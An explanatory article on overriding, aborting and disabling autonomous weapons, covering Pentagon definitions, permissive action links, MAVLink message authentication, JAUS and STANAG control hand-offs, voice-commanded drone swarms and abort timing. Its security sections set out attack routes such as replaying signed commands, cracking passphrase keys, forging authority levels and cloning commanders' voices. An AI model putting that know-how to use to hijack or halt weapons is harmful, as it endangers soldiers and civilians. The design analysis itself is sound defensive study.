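# Who can stop or alter an autonomous weapon: override codes, remote links and kill switches

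## What it means to stop or alter a weapon in the field

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some are decades old, like the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. Others are small explosive drones with a camera and a computer on board. The crew, their chain of command, the manufacturer, any separate software supplier, and the government that bought the weapon or allowed its sale may each be able to stop it or change what it does after it has gone into use. An override is a human command that replaces what the weapon would otherwise do. A kill switch is any means to disable the weapon remotely.

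A weapon's own side may be unable to stop it, or someone else may be able to. These problems are hard to solve, largely because a fix for one tends to worsen the other.

### Three types of weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the debate borrows the US military's terms, which come from the glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive, so the definitions here come from the 2023 text.

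Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon system, once activated, can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy drone arguably fits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that the Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. A newer candidate is the V2U, an explosive drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that reportedly finds and attacks targets with no operator involved.

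An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has had on its ships since 1980. A person normally controls the gun directly, but when more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

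A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes. An operator flew the early versions until the final dive, though their guidance could keep chasing the selected target if the connection dropped.

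The definitions of the three types depend on who selects the target, not on how easily people can stop the weapon. The Congressional Research Service classes "fire and forget" guided missiles as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target, even though there may be no way to call such a missile off after launch. A Phalanx in automatic mode counts as autonomous, although its crew can switch it off.

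A weapon's type also depends on how people use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as supervised by an operator who can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Conversely, the maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, says that a human operator performs its strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report on the drone's use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously there, which the maker disputes.

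An operator's choice of target can become outdated. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Under the directive, a particular formation is a "specific target group" but a model of tank in general is not, so it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks. The commander would want to redirect the swarm or call it off. Whether that is possible depends on the equipment and radio conditions, not on the weapon's official type.

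Officials and journalists often describe the same three types as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Horowitz would drop the phrase because it suggests constant oversight, which even ordinary missiles lack. He also points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop. A Pentagon official nonetheless told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". That could mean only that an operator approves a mission in the morning, not that the operator can stop the drone in the afternoon.

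### Five ways to stop a weapon and three ways to alter it

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains the fullest public list of stopping functions. It sets out short recommended rules for engineers, covering unmanned vehicles and weapons of every kind. The rules are advisory, and some are qualified, such as the rule that operators should be able to abort a mission "if appropriate and feasible".

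The earliest way to stop an attack is to withhold permission to fire. The guide recommends that a weapon fire only with the consent of a human, or of controlling software that works within criteria an operator has set or checked. One way to do this is to build in a checkpoint, a fixed moment when a person or a simple, testable program reviews what the weapon is about to do. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only if the reviewer approves, while a supervised one attacks unless the reviewer steps in. If the radio fails at that moment, the semi-autonomous weapon holds its fire, but the supervised one carries on unless its designers have provided for the failure.

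An abort comes later and calls off one attack, leaving the weapon ready for another. The guide recommends an abort function that moves the system to a safe state.

Making a weapon safe is a separate act. The guide defines a safe state as one in which the risk is acceptable for what the weapon is doing and where it is. An armed weapon is unsafe in storage but counts as safe "(except to the enemy)" during an attack. Under the guide, crews should also treat any system as unsafe until they have verified otherwise, and load and power its weapons as late as they can.

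Recall means bringing the weapon back or sending it to another recovery point. It only works for weapons that can land or dock. It can also bring an unsafe system back to base, which the guide lists among its safety concerns.

Last, people can destroy or disable the weapon, for example by blowing it up in the air, cutting its motor or shutting down its computer for good. The term "kill switch" usually refers to this method. It is also the worst method to use by mistake, because a false kill command may destroy the weapon, not just end one attack as a false abort would.

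Altering a weapon means giving it new orders, settings or target data. New orders change what it does on its current mission, such as when an operator redirects it or takes over the controls. New settings or target data change how it carries out its existing orders, including the area in which it may attack, the kinds of object it looks for and the mode it runs in. Switching a Phalanx to automatic, for example, is a large change of setting.

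New software alters a weapon most deeply, because the change outlasts the mission and engineers can load it onto every copy of the weapon. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, the Department of Defense wants proof that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone could use the same route to load a harmful change just as quickly. Weapons that learn in the field would in effect alter themselves. Anything they learn after testing invalidates the test results, so the guide recommends that operators be able to switch learning off.

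Stopping a weapon and altering it sometimes overlap. Someone who can shrink a drone's permitted attack area to nothing can stop it from attacking without using a kill switch.

### The path of a command

If a commander wants to call off an attack by a drone that is already on its way, the order has to pass through five places.

Stopping or altering a weapon in the field starts with the commander, who must know that something is wrong. In the safety guide, this person is the "command entity", a human with the authority to let others control the system and to withdraw that permission. A commander with poor information about events will not give the order.

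The order next goes to the operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the 2023 directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person. The safety guide's "control entity", however, may be a human or software, so on some systems the commander's order could go to a program. A human operator may fail to pass the order on because they don't realize which functions are running autonomously, or because two operators are in the middle of a handover. To prevent the second problem, the guide calls for one operator to keep active control throughout. The operator may also have no time to act, which is why the Phalanx has an automatic mode.

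The operator's order travels over the control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the weapon and data back from it. The part that carries commands, settings or software to the weapon is the uplink. An enemy can jam the link with noise or spoof it with false signals, and distance or terrain can also break it. A weapon that no longer receives valid commands, for any reason, is in a state of lost link. Some weapons have no control link at all. Horowitz imagines a missile that uses AI to find enemy aircraft where communications do not work, and he says nobody could overrule it after launch. He may be right that this leaves no gap in human responsibility, because a commander authorized the shot and an operator took it, but the missile is no easier to stop.

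If the message arrives, the weapon's computer first checks that the command comes from someone entitled to give it (authentication). The weapon must then be able to move from its present state to the one ordered. Engineers set out the possible moves in what the directive calls a state transition matrix. If the matrix has no transition from "final dive" to "safe", the weapon cannot carry out an order to make that change, even if the order is genuine and the link is perfect.

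Finally, the computer must act on something physical, such as the motor or the fuze, which sets off the warhead. A broken wire can prevent this. A crew can instantly stop a Phalanx gun from firing, but shells already in the air will fly on.

The crew also needs a message back confirming that the drone has broken off its attack, and jamming can block that message too. Without it, the crew must still treat the drone as dangerous, even if it has stopped.

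### Who may hold the power

The table shows what each party could do in principle. On a given weapon some of them may have no power at all.

| Party | Ways to stop the weapon | Ways to alter it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Withhold permission, abort, make safe, recall, sometimes disable | New orders and settings | Needs time and usually a working link |
| Higher headquarters | Withdraw the operator's authority; order an abort or recall | New orders, target data, rules on which modes crews may use | Usually acts through the operator |
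| Contractor | Disable it through maintenance access; withhold repairs | New settings and software | Needs access to the fielded weapon |
| AI developer | Cut off a model that runs on the developer's own servers | Retrain or replace the model | Little reach over a copy stored in the weapon |
| Network operator | Cut or restrict the control link | None directly, unless it can also forge commands | Matters only if the weapon needs that network |
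| Exporting state | Refuse the sale; later withhold parts or support | Decide which software and data the buyer gets | Weak once the buyer can manage alone |
| Enemy | Jam the link, forge a stop command, shoot the weapon down | Forge orders, feed false data, tamper with parts before delivery | Must defeat the weapon's protections |

The clearest official statement on interference by contractors, AI developers or enemies is the White House memorandum of June 2026. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum is good evidence that officials fear such interference, but it does not establish that any supplier has had that power over a weapon. On exports, the directive requires approval for foreign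 sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. This lets Washington block a sale, which is much simpler than controlling weapons already delivered.

### The central conflict

Each added way to stop a weapon also gives the wrong person a way to stop it. An abort command needs a receiver that is switched on and software that acts on incoming messages, and an enemy who can imitate the right message can use both. An enemy can also exploit a contractor's maintenance port or a kill switch that a government requires before allowing a sale.

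The first version of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions and warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Whether or not the drafters intended this, the newer wording is broader, because someone who halts a weapon interferes with it without controlling it. A single paragraph of the White House memorandum requires both that AI systems be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, and that no outsider be able to disable them. A weapon can meet both requirements only if it can reliably tell an authorized command from any other.

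Horowitz writes that the war in Ukraine has shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. A drone that operates without a radio link is much harder for an enemy to interfere with, but its own crew cannot call it back.

Limits fixed before launch offer a partial solution. Under the directive, a weapon should finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or get further input from an operator. A timer that ends the attack after ten minutes needs no uplink, so there is no radio command for an outsider to forge. But it cannot respond to anything the commander learns before then, such as that a bus has pulled up beside the target. A limit on area has a further weakness if the weapon relies on satellite navigation, because an enemy can spoof the satellite signal.

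## How a weapon checks who is giving the order

The best documented code lock on any weapon is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded switch inside many American nuclear weapons. It prevents people from using a weapon without permission, but it cannot stop one that is already on its way. Its designers could assume that few people would overhear the code, whereas designers of a drone that takes orders by radio have to assume that the enemy hears every order.

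### The lock on nuclear weapons

Around 1960, American inspectors visited NATO airfields where allied pilots sat in aircraft ready to take off with fully operational US nuclear bombs. At one airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told the inspectors he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

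A permissive action link (PAL) checks who is giving the order better than a sentry can. War on the Rocks explains that someone must enter the right code before the warhead will arm. PALs supplement the administrative rules on who may use a weapon, according to an official paper on the website The President and the Bomb. A person needs the code to enable the weapon or, in some cases, even to get at it.

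The right code enables the circuits that prepare the weapon for use, but it does not set the weapon off. The crew must still complete the other steps. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, sensors inside the weapon must then detect the events of a real delivery in the right order, such as free fall and particular changes in acceleration and pressure. A thief who had the code but no aircraft or missile would still struggle to set the weapon off.

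The codes have grown longer. The table shows how long it would take to try every code at 1,000 a second, far faster than anyone could operate the older switches.

| PAL category | Code | Possible codes | Time to try them all | Limit on wrong tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four digits | 10,000 | 10 seconds | None listed |
| B | Four digits | 10,000 | 10 seconds | Later versions lock until someone resets them |
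| C | Six digits | 1 million | 17 minutes | Yes |
| D | Six digits, several valid codes | 1 million | 17 minutes | Yes |
| F | Twelve digits | 1 trillion | 32 years | Yes |

Limiting the number of tries can improve security more than adding digits. If a lock allowed three tries at a four-digit code, a thief would have a 0.03% chance of guessing it. In the later designs, entering too many wrong codes or trying to wire around the switch makes the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it.

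That penalty suits a bomb in a bunker but would be disastrous on a drone, because anyone with a transmitter could lock out its owners by sending a few wrong codes. A weapon that takes commands by radio has to keep working however many bad messages it receives, so its designers must make each guess very unlikely to succeed.

Nuclear forces also try to ensure that nobody can get at a weapon alone. Under the two-person rule, two authorized people must be present, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Some early mechanical locks had four-digit codes so that two people could each know half. This gave limited protection, because a person who knew two of the digits needed at most 100 tries to find the others. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might defeat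 a weapon's controls.

An easily guessed code doesn't protect a weapon. By one disputed account, the unlock code at American missile silos was eight zeros for a time.

A permissive action link (PAL) works only before the weapon is launched. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president has authorized a strike. Public descriptions of PALs don't include a code for recalling a warhead after launch. Such a code would need a receiver that worked throughout the flight, and an enemy could use it too, as with any abort command.

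Bombers allow a compromise. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, but a separate coded system prevented them from using the weapons until an authorization code arrived. Headquarters could therefore stop an attack by withholding the code, without having to get a recall order through. An enemy could also stop the attack by blocking the message, as with a drone that needs permission to fire.

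### How a drone recognizes a genuine command

A fixed password sent by radio is insecure after its first use, because anyone in range can record it and send it again. Message authentication avoids this by never transmitting the secret. The sender and receiver hold the same key, which the sender uses to compute a short number, called a tag, from each message. The receiver repeats the computation and accepts the message only if it gets the same tag.

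MAVLink 2, a protocol for messages between drones and their ground stations, is a useful example because its rules are public. Military links often use secret methods, but the principle is similar. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how the protocol authenticates messages.

Before the flight, someone creates a secret key of 32 bytes, usually on the ground station, and copies it to the drone over a secure connection such as a USB cable. Now suppose the operator orders the drone to return home. The ground station puts the order into a packet along with a header, an error-checking code (the CRC), a number identifying the radio link and the time. It places the secret key in front of all this and runs the result through SHA-256, a public mathematical function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different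 output. The ground station keeps the first 48 bits as the tag:

tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + CRC + link number + timestamp)

The plus signs mean that the pieces are joined end to end. The ground station adds 13 bytes to the packet: one for the link number, six for the timestamp and six for the tag. It does not send the key. If an enemy intercepts the packet and changes "return home" to "fly to this position", the old tag no longer matches, and the enemy cannot compute a new one without the key. The CRC does not prevent this kind of tampering, because it is designed to catch accidental errors and anyone can compute the correct CRC for a false message.

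Tags alone don't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. A replayed order could restart an attack that the crew had called off. MAVLink guards against replay with a timestamp, which counts steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015 and must increase with every message. The drone discards a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. The attacker can't substitute a newer timestamp, because the tag is calculated partly from the original one and would no longer match.

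A drone whose clock reset whenever it restarted might accept recordings of old orders, so MAVLink recommends saving the time regularly, ideally at least once a minute. A genuine message with a later time moves the drone's clock forward, but a message with a bad tag must never do so. Otherwise, an attacker could send a false message dated far in the future, and the drone would reject its owner's real orders as out of date. The drone also keeps a separate record of message times for each link, because a message sent over a slow radio may arrive after a newer one sent over Wi-Fi.

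Under these rules, an attacker can still deliver an order late. The attacker could record an order while jamming the drone's reception of it, then transmit the recording 30 seconds later. The drone will accept the recording if nothing newer has arrived from that sender on that link. A drone flying at 50 meters a second covers 3 kilometers in the minute that an order stays valid. Designers could shorten that period, but then a drone whose clock had drifted slightly would reject genuine orders.

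The tag is very hard to guess because there are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possibilities. A forger making 1,000 independent guesses a second would need roughly 8,900 years on average, and about 6,200 years to have an even chance of success. An enemy who attacked 10,000 drones at once, each at that rate, could expect the first success after about 11 months. One drone would then accept one false message, but the enemy would not have learned the key.

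An easier attack is to guess the key. A forger who has recorded one genuine packet can test keys against its tag on their own computer. This sends nothing to the drone, so a limit on tries can't prevent it. A key of 32 random bytes has too many possibilities for any computer to search. But MAVLink also lets people make a key from a phrase they type in. If the phrase is among the million most common ones, a computer testing a million phrases a second will find it within a second. Stealing the key is easier still, and it could expose every drone that shares it.

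Many drones can run without any of these checks. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has signing switched off by default, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Even with signing turned on, an autopilot with no key accepts every message. Another setting requires tags on all connections except USB, which is convenient for maintenance but lets anyone who can plug in a cable send commands without a tag.

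MAVLink suggests always accepting unsigned status reports from telemetry radios, to make the radios easier to use. It also lets a ground station display messages with bad tags, because the owner of a lost drone with a corrupted key may still want to see its position, but it recommends showing a very conspicuous warning in that case. Showing a person a doubtful position is much less risky than letting a drone act on a doubtful order, so a weapon's designers would need to handle the two differently.

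Changing keys involves a similar compromise. According to an older version of PX4's instructions, an autopilot with signing active accepts a new key only in a message signed with the old one, and it rejects any change of key while the vehicle is armed, meaning ready to run its motors. This prevents an intruder from locking out the operator mid-flight, but an operator who discovers during a flight that the key has leaked cannot replace it until the drone lands.

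### Who outranks whom

A valid tag proves that the sender has the key. If a lieutenant and a captain share one key, the tag does not show which of them sent an order. It also doesn't determine whose order takes priority, so the drone needs further rules for that.

The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), a set of standards for military and other robots, ranks controllers' authority by number. The summary in SAE International's *AS5710 JAUS Core Service Set* lists a service for "preemptable exclusive control", which means that one controller commands the robot at a time but another with more authority can take over. OpenJAUS's *Message SetAuthority* (2019), part of an online reference to the standard, gives a range from 0 to 255, with 255 the highest authority.

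OpenJAUS's *AccessControl* uses authority levels to decide who can control a robot. When nobody has control, a controller needs at least the robot's default level, say 50, to take charge. A lieutenant with level 100 asks for control and gets it. A captain with level 150 then asks, and the robot switches to the captain and notifies the lieutenant's station that it has lost control. When a second captain with level 150 asks, the robot rejects the request because a newcomer needs a higher level than the current controller.

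Control also lapses unless the controller keeps resetting a timer on the robot by asking for control again. If the captain's station is silent for too long, the robot returns to its default level and the lieutenant can take over again. This prevents a broken radio from leaving the robot without a usable controller. But an enemy who jams the captain for long enough can in effect return the robot to the lieutenant, whose orders the captain may have been trying to replace.

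Control can also change by agreement instead of by rank. OpenJAUS describes a handoff procedure in which requests join a queue and the robot relays the answer to each: yes, no or wait. Two captains of equal rank could use it to transfer a robot.

The scheme is weak because, according to OpenJAUS's *Message RequestControl*, a station states its own authority code when it requests control. The access rules compare these codes but don't verify them cryptographically, so a robot that relied on the rules alone would accept anyone who claimed level 255. Adding a tag made with a shared key to each request would keep out strangers, but a lieutenant with that key could still claim a general's level. To prevent that, each rank or station needs its own key, and the robot needs a list of the highest level allowed for each key. MAVLink's standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link, although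 the protocol itself would allow more.

NATO approaches the problem differently in STANAG 4586, a standard meant to let one country's control station work with another country's drone. A draft of the third edition gives the rules for taking control of a drone. NATO (2017) has since issued a newer edition.

The draft splits control into levels. At levels 1 and 2, a station only receives pictures and other sensor data. Level 3 adds control of the payload, which may be a camera or a weapon. Level 4 is control of the drone in flight, and level 5 covers launch and recovery. The levels are independent, so one station can fly the drone while another operates what it carries. A commander who wants to call off an attack may have to reach two crews, or at least know which one can stop the weapon.

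A station asks for control by sending a message marked as a request or an override. If another station already has control, the drone denies an ordinary request. An override succeeds unless the current station is also asserting override. Unlike a JAUS request, the message has no field for rank. If a forward team is flying a drone with override asserted and brigade headquarters wants control, headquarters can't force the change through the drone under the draft's rules. It has to call the team and order them to give up control.

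The one exception to this equality is that the station flying the aircraft can take over a payload by requesting it, even if another station is operating that payload. This rule is sensible for safety, because the pilot is responsible for the whole aircraft, but it also lets anyone who seizes control of the flight seize the weapon.

The draft also lets stations monitor each other's authorization messages, so a headquarters can see who controls which drone before it tries to override anyone. If a drone has only one directional antenna, the two stations have to coordinate when it will turn from one to the other.

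Like the JAUS rules, these messages do little to prove who is sending them. Each one carries the sender's identification number and may carry a checksum, which is the sum of its bytes. An enemy can copy the number and calculate the checksum. The draft leaves encryption to separate NATO work, so the underlying radio link has to provide the real protection. The draft does require two commands to end a flight deliberately, one to arm the termination system and one to trigger it. This works well against an operator pressing the wrong button, but it does almost nothing to stop an intruder, who can send both commands.

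### A password for a sentry gun

Some weapons check people by voice. The best known is South Korea's SGR-A1, a fixed robotic gun for the demilitarized zone on the border with North Korea. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the gun treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and uses voice recognition and an access code to try to identify each person it detects.

The gun uses the password to check people who approach it. A South Korean soldier who gives the right password can pass as a friend, but no public account suggests that the password is also an override that lets someone redirect the gun or shut it down. The gun's operators would need a separate way to do that.

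The gun's response to a wrong answer is less certain. PhoneArena's *Did you know that Samsung used to make military and security technology?* reports that the gun can sound an alarm or fire. PhoneArena is a consumer technology site and the article is partly a joke, so it is weak evidence of how the gun behaves in service. The manufacturer's brochure, Samsung Techwin's *Samsung SGR Series*, offers lethal weapons as well as loudspeakers and spotlights, which would allow a milder response.

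A spoken password has the faults of a fixed radio code. An enemy soldier hiding nearby can overhear it and use it, or play back a recording, until someone changes it. It also works only within earshot. PhoneArena reports that the gun can identify and shoot a target more than 3 kilometers away, which is too far for anyone to answer a challenge.

If a PAL rejects the right code, the crew loses time and perhaps the use of a weapon, but a sentry gun that rejects the right password because the wind is blowing or the soldier is out of breath may shoot one of its own side. A more lenient check would protect that soldier but let more intruders through.

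### Orders in plain English

A larger project aims to let people command weapons by talking to them. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator", software that would control groups of drones and other unmanned vehicles. It should turn a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic [touch] input into machine execution", according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, launched the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new Pentagon body for autonomous weapons.

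Having a specially trained person fly each drone by remote control does not scale to a swarm, so the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to give orders in plain English, as Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* describes. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) presents the contest as a sign that the military is moving beyond buying drones in bulk to the harder problem of commanding them.

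Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI entered a six-month Pentagon contest for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on the military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Google got further and was among the successful applicants, but it withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

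A system of this sort needs several steps to turn a spoken order into drone commands. Suppose a commander says, "Drones four to nine, stop the attack and circle north of the river." Speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A language model then turns the text into a structured order, with fields for which drones should act, what they should do, and where. Ordinary software can check that the order is allowed and convert it into commands for each drone, and the radio sends these commands with authentication tags.

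The language model in this example is used for translation. People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that it would be critical to restrict generative AI to that role and keep humans in the loop, according to DroneDJ (2026), because language models make errors and invent things. The restriction is sensible, but a model that never chooses a target can still send a weapon to the wrong place by translating "north of the river" as "south of the river."

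If the model can only fill in a form with a fixed list of actions and a permitted area, ordinary software can reject an order to attack a place outside that area. The software cannot detect a mix-up between two places inside the area. A form with few options is also easier to test than a model that writes commands freely, but it gives commanders less of the flexibility that made plain English attractive.

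The orchestrator also changes what a tag proves. When an operator presses a button on a ground station, the tag shows that the order came from that station. But an orchestrator that has the key will put a valid tag on any order it accepts, including one it misheard or one from a stranger who got hold of the microphone, and the drones can't detect the problem from the tag. An enemy may therefore be able to give orders by imitating an authorized person's voice, without having to guess a 48-bit tag.

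### Words, speaker and authority

A voice-controlled weapon has to recognize the words, identify the speaker, and check whether that person has the right to give this order now. Software can do any one of these correctly and still get the others wrong.

Engineers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. This rate counts every error equally, so it can hide the ones that change an order's meaning. Dropping "the" from the five-word order "Do not attack the bridge" leaves its meaning unchanged and dropping "not" reverses it, but the error rate is 20% in both cases.

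If the software gets 95% of words right and its mistakes are independent, it will transcribe a ten-word order perfectly only about 60% of the time. At 99%, the figure rises to about 90%. A rate measured in a quiet room is also a poor guide to how the software will perform with engines, gunfire and a frightened speaker, so the military would need to test it in those conditions, with the actual radios and microphones.

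To recognize a speaker, the software scores how closely a voice matches a stored sample, and its designers choose the minimum score it will accept. Raising that minimum keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine commanders, perhaps including one who is shouting at a drone to stop. If the software accepts 1% of impostors' attempts, an impostor who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of being accepted at least once.

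Voice cloning makes it harder for a weapon to check who is giving an order. Cloning software uses recordings of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them, and an enemy can collect recordings of commanders when they talk on the radio. Asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase stops an impostor who has only old recordings, but it may not stop one whose software can generate any phrase on demand.

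Software that tries to detect cloned voices can raise mostly false alarms when fake orders are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 2% of genuine orders. Out of 10,000 orders, it will probably catch the one fake, but it will also raise about 200 false alarms. After that many false alarms, crews may well ignore the real one. If the system automatically blocks every flagged order, about 200 genuine orders will not get through, and some of them may be orders to stop.

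Even perfect speaker recognition would not show that the speaker has the authority to give an order. A captain may have handed over command an hour ago, command a different unit, or be held at gunpoint by an enemy. To check authority, the system needs a list of who may give which orders to which weapons, and someone has to keep that list up to date during a battle. The numerical ranks in JAUS have the same problem.

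Read-back catches errors in the wording of an order. The orchestrator repeats the order, and the commander confirms it before the drones act on it, much as pilots repeat instructions to air traffic controllers. The orchestrator should repeat the structured order that the drones will receive, because repeating the transcript would not reveal any error the language model made afterward. Read-back does not stop an impostor, who would confirm a false order.

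Read-back also takes time, which matters most when someone is trying to stop an attack. Designers could require it for an order to attack and let an order to stop take effect at once, because wrongly hearing "stop" would usually do less harm than wrongly hearing "attack". But an enemy with a loudspeaker or a cloned voice could then quickly halt the swarm, so the stop command still needs some proof of who is giving it.

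A second factor provides some of that proof. It could be a physical token plugged into the radio, a code typed on a keypad, or a button that only works on an authorized device. If an impostor has a 1% chance of passing the voice check and three tries at a random four-digit code, the chance of passing both is about 3 in a million, assuming the two checks fail independently. They may not, because a soldier who captures a commander along with the radio has the voice, the token and possibly the code. Requiring a second person in another place to approve an attack would guard against that, but it would add another radio message that has to get through.

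## Calling off an attack that has begun

An order to stop an attack has to take effect before the weapon hits. When a drone is diving on a truck, the crew has only seconds, and may spend most of them working out that something is wrong. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons says that engineers should design AI systems with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle sets no time limit. How late a crew can step in depends on the kind of weapon.

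### Ways to stop an attack in progress

AeroVironment, the American company that makes the Switchblade drones, calls its abort function a "wave-off". ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) reports the company's claim that an operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then order another. The operator sends a signal over the uplink. According to the patent abstract on Google Patents, the drone then leaves its "terminal homing mode", in which it steers itself at the target, and goes back to searching. It can also do this without a command if its software detects that the scene has changed.

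A drone called off mid-attack still has to pull out of its dive, and past a certain point it cannot turn hard enough to miss. *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, a patent on RPX Insight, claims a drone that keeps an escape path open while it homes in, outside what the patent calls a "closed maneuver limit cone". A second patent of the same name on RPX Insight covers a drone that keeps enough energy and maneuverability to break off.

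A rough calculation shows how close that point can be. An object accelerating sideways at a rate *a* moves ½*at*² to the side in time *t*. Suppose the drone has to miss by 30 meters and can accelerate sideways at 20 meters per second squared, about twice the force of gravity. It needs √(2 × 30 ÷ 20), or 1.7 seconds, so the command must reach it at least that long before impact. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2* gives a sprint speed of 185 kilometers an hour, or 51 meters a second, at which the drone would cover about 90 meters in that time. The miss distance and the acceleration are invented, but the result fits the description of the smaller Switchblade 300 in *AeroVironment Switchblade*, which says the operator can cancel until a few seconds before impact.

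Some cruise missiles and guided bombs can receive an abort message in flight. Controllers can redirect the American Block IV Tomahawk, for example, to a different target by satellite link. An abort message has to identify the individual missile and pass its authentication check. Depending on the design, the missile may then fly to a preset disposal point, such as an empty stretch of sea, or keep its fuze from arming so that it crashes without setting off the warhead. The crash can still kill people because of the missile's speed and leftover fuel. The message comes too late once the missile can no longer reach a safe place or miss the target.

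Crews can call off some anti-aircraft missiles by turning off the radar beam that guides them. In semi-active homing, a ship or ground battery points the beam at the target, and the missile steers toward the reflection. Without the beam, the missile has nothing to follow, but it keeps flying. If it is already close, it may still pass near enough to the aircraft for its fuze to set off the warhead.

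On an air-defense gun or missile battery, the operator's hold-fire control interrupts the firing sequence, so that no firing signal reaches the next round or missile. Headquarters can order the same thing by voice or data message. In US military terminology, "cease engagement" is an order to stop firing at one target but let missiles already in flight continue to it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, keep missiles in flight from hitting. Neither order affects shells already in the air.

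The most drastic method is the flight termination system, which safety officers at test ranges use to destroy a missile or rocket that goes off course. An officer sends one coded radio signal to arm the system and another to trigger it. A receiver on the missile then fires small explosive charges that split the motor or fuel tanks, or on some vehicles it shuts off the engine. This ends powered flight, but the pieces keep falling, so the officer has to act before the missile reaches a point where they could land on a town. The system stops working when the missile flies out of range of the transmitter or when a planned step in the flight disarms it. Armed forces generally fit these systems to missiles they test, not to the ones they fire in war, because an enemy who learned the codes could destroy every missile in flight.

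### The time budget

An abort can work only if it takes effect before the weapon reaches its target. The time available is the weapon's distance from the target divided by its speed. In that time, the operator must notice the problem, decide what to do and get the command through the link, and the weapon must respond.

A drone 1,500 meters from its target and flying toward it at 75 meters a second will hit in 20 seconds. The delays in the table are invented but plausible. The second column of times is for another drone that starts its attack at the same moment. The same operator oversees both drones and can only decide about one attack at a time.

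| Step | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 6 s | 6 s |
| Waiting while the operator decides about the first drone | 0 s | 5 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 5 s |
| Link delay | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Weapon's response | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total needed | 15.5 s | 20.5 s |
| Time available | 20 s | 20 s |

The abort process takes 15.5 seconds. A drone flying at 75 meters a second covers 1,163 meters in that time, so the process has to begin while the drone is at least that far from its target. The operator can stop the first drone with 4.5 seconds to spare, but the second hits its target half a second before the abort would have taken effect.

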